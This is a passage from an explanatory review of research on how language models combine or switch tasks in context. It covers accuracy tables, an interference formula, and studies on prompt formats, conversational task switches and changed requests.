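| Llama 2 7B | 74 | 99 | 7 | 96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88 | 100 | 52 | 97 |
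| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 100 | 72 | 100 |

Each of these models scored at least 98% on every one of the simple tasks alone.

The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Xu and colleagues count the share of correct words, so a model that writes "685 cat" gets half the marks. A model that writes "BELL FORD" has also done one of the two tasks, but it gets no marks if the words have to match in order. Llama 2 7B scored 74%, but as few as 48% of its answers may have been completely right. For Llama 2 70B that share is at least 94%, so the contrast is real at that size.

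Xu and colleagues explain it by whether the two tasks draw on separate features of the input. The linear attention formula from the theory of task vectors shows how this could work. Let u be the number in the query and v the word. Let (a_i, y_i) be the examples of the number task and (b_j, z_j) those of the word task. The prediction is then

ŷ = Σ_i y_i (a_i · u) + Σ_j z_j (b_j · v) + [Σ_i y_i (a_i · v) + Σ_j z_j (b_j · u)]

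The first two sums apply each task to its own part. The bracket is the disturbance, where examples of one task act on input meant for the other. If the model's representations of numbers and words don't overlap, every product in the bracket is zero. When both tasks take the same kind of word, the bracket generally isn't zero. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which is far simpler than Llama.

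"685 CAT" is the closest these experiments come to a mixed-generation answer, because its two output units come from different tasks. The high scores are encouraging, but here the kind of input shows which task applies. In the antonym–capital–French prompt, "Greece" partly indicates its task, but "upper" has both an antonym and a French translation, so only its position determines which is correct. If the explanation is right, interference should be rarer for "Greece" than for the other two words.

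The low scores for successive steps may be due to missing information rather than interference, because a prompt with only simple examples never shows how to combine them.

### When more examples make things worse

A year later, the same three researchers and a new first author ran a better test. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added up to 10 examples of the combined task to the prompt and varied the number of examples of each simple task from 2 to 30. The examples appeared in random order. In one of the nine combinations, an asterisk means replacing each word with its opposite and a hash means swapping the two words, so "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor".

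Extra combined examples helped, but extra simple examples usually lowered accuracy. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each simple task rose from 2 to 30, and accuracy fell for most of the 12 models.

Many of the wrong answers came from doing only one of the two tasks. In the opposites-and-swap combination, adding examples of opposites made the models more likely to give the opposites without swapping them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model matches the query to examples of any task, with a probability proportional to how many examples that task has. The probability can't be strictly proportional, because accuracy still averaged about 64% across the models in one comparison where the prompt had 60 simple examples and only two combined ones (3% of the total). The models must have recognised most of the combined queries and followed the simple examples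 in only a minority of cases.

The symbols seem to attract the model to the wrong examples. When the researchers replaced the asterisk and hash with parentheses in the combined examples and the query, but not in the simple examples, adding simple examples made little difference to accuracy. The prompt still grew by the same number of examples, so its length can't be the main reason for the harm. When they changed the words and kept the symbols, the number of simple examples still affected accuracy, though the trend changed for some models.

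Labelling each example as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite" raised average accuracy in all nine models tested, by between 0.1 and 11.4 points. But extra simple examples still did harm. Writing out the intermediate step in the combined examples didn't prevent it either. What worked better was a format that gave every example the same numbered steps and put question marks where a simple example had nothing to show:

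| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap only | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Combined | * Rich Humble # | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |

In prompts with 60 simple and two combined examples, this format brought the average to about 73%, compared with 67% when only the combined examples showed their steps. Adding simple examples then helped most models, although some of the small ones still didn't improve. The same examples can evidently help or harm, depending on whether the prompt makes clear where in the process they belong.

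A mixed-generation prompt already makes this clear. Adding one-word antonym examples with the same "Q:" and "A:" to strengthen the antonyms could make the model stop after one word or keep producing antonyms.

These results don't settle whether the most recent examples matter most. In a side test on two models, the order of the examples changed accuracy drastically, so Liu and colleagues shuffled them in all their other tests. They also didn't test the strongest models of the time.

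### Changing the subject in a conversation

When a conversation switches tasks, the old task is the one the model has seen most recently. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four chat models six turns of one task, with the correct answers filled in, and then a question from another task. After six turns of summarising news, Mistral 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice algebra was 22.6% lower than with no earlier conversation. After six turns of judging film reviews, it was 12.2% higher. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 40% would count as 20%. When the new task was judging film reviews, accuracy changed by less than 3% in 11 of the 12 switches.

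The size of such effects depends heavily on the baseline. Mistral's algebra score rose by 32.9% after six turns of algebra and by 12.2% after a switch from film reviews. The score after the switch was therefore about 16% lower than the score after the algebra turns.

*Multimodal Task Interference* uses this second kind of baseline, with earlier turns from the same task as the final question. This keeps the number of turns equal, but, as with the same-task baseline for mixed answers, part of a "loss" may just be missing help from relevant examples. The researchers tested four models on three text tasks and three image tasks, again with correct answers filled in. These are the average relative changes in per cent when the conversation moved between text and images:

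| Model | Text to image: 1 earlier turn | 5 earlier turns | Image to text: 1 earlier turn | 5 earlier turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.7 | −35.5 | +0.9 | −4.5 |
| Gemma-3n | −18.9 | −42.7 | −2.1 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | −19.8 | −29.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Pixtral | −12.9 | −19.0 | +0.6 | −3.2 |

The largest single drop was 62.6%, when GPT-4.1-mini switched from three multiple-choice maths questions to a question about a picture. The opposite switch caused a drop of only 4.8%.

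The researchers think a run of text locks the models into text-only reasoning, so they neglect the picture. Another possible explanation is the scoring. All three image tasks compare the model's wording with short reference answers or captions, so a change of style lowers the score, while two of the three text tasks only require choosing the right option from a fixed set. GPT-4.1-mini gave longer answers about pictures after text questions, which fits this explanation. However, style can't explain the whole effect. In Qwen3-VL, switches within text or within images lowered scores by an average of only 3.2% after five turns, even though half of the tasks involved were the same strictly scored image tasks. Some answers also changed in substance, as when "ball" became "frisbee" after a run of film reviews.

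Switching between tasks that need reasoning and tasks that don't caused no clear extra loss. Changing the form of the answer had a significant effect in some models and none in others. An antonym, a capital and a French word are all single words of text, so an answer that mixes them avoids the kinds of change that did the most damage. But the effect of a switch depends on its direction, so an antonym after a French word may be harder than a French word after an antonym. This is another reason to test subtasks in more orders than Li and colleagues did.

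*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, on requests that users spelled out over several turns. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the user proposed a change to the request and went ahead with it, and by 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then dropped it. In a neutral control, clarification that changed nothing about the task still lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The extra discussion alone might therefore explain most of the first loss and over half of the second, without an old or abandoned request lingering in the context.

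Researchers could apply the same control to mixed answers by putting eight lines of French translation before the usual antonym–capital–French examples. If the model then translated "upper" instead of giving its antonym, the earlier task would still be affecting its answers. Eight lines of unrelated text in the same place would show how much the extra length alone reduces accuracy.
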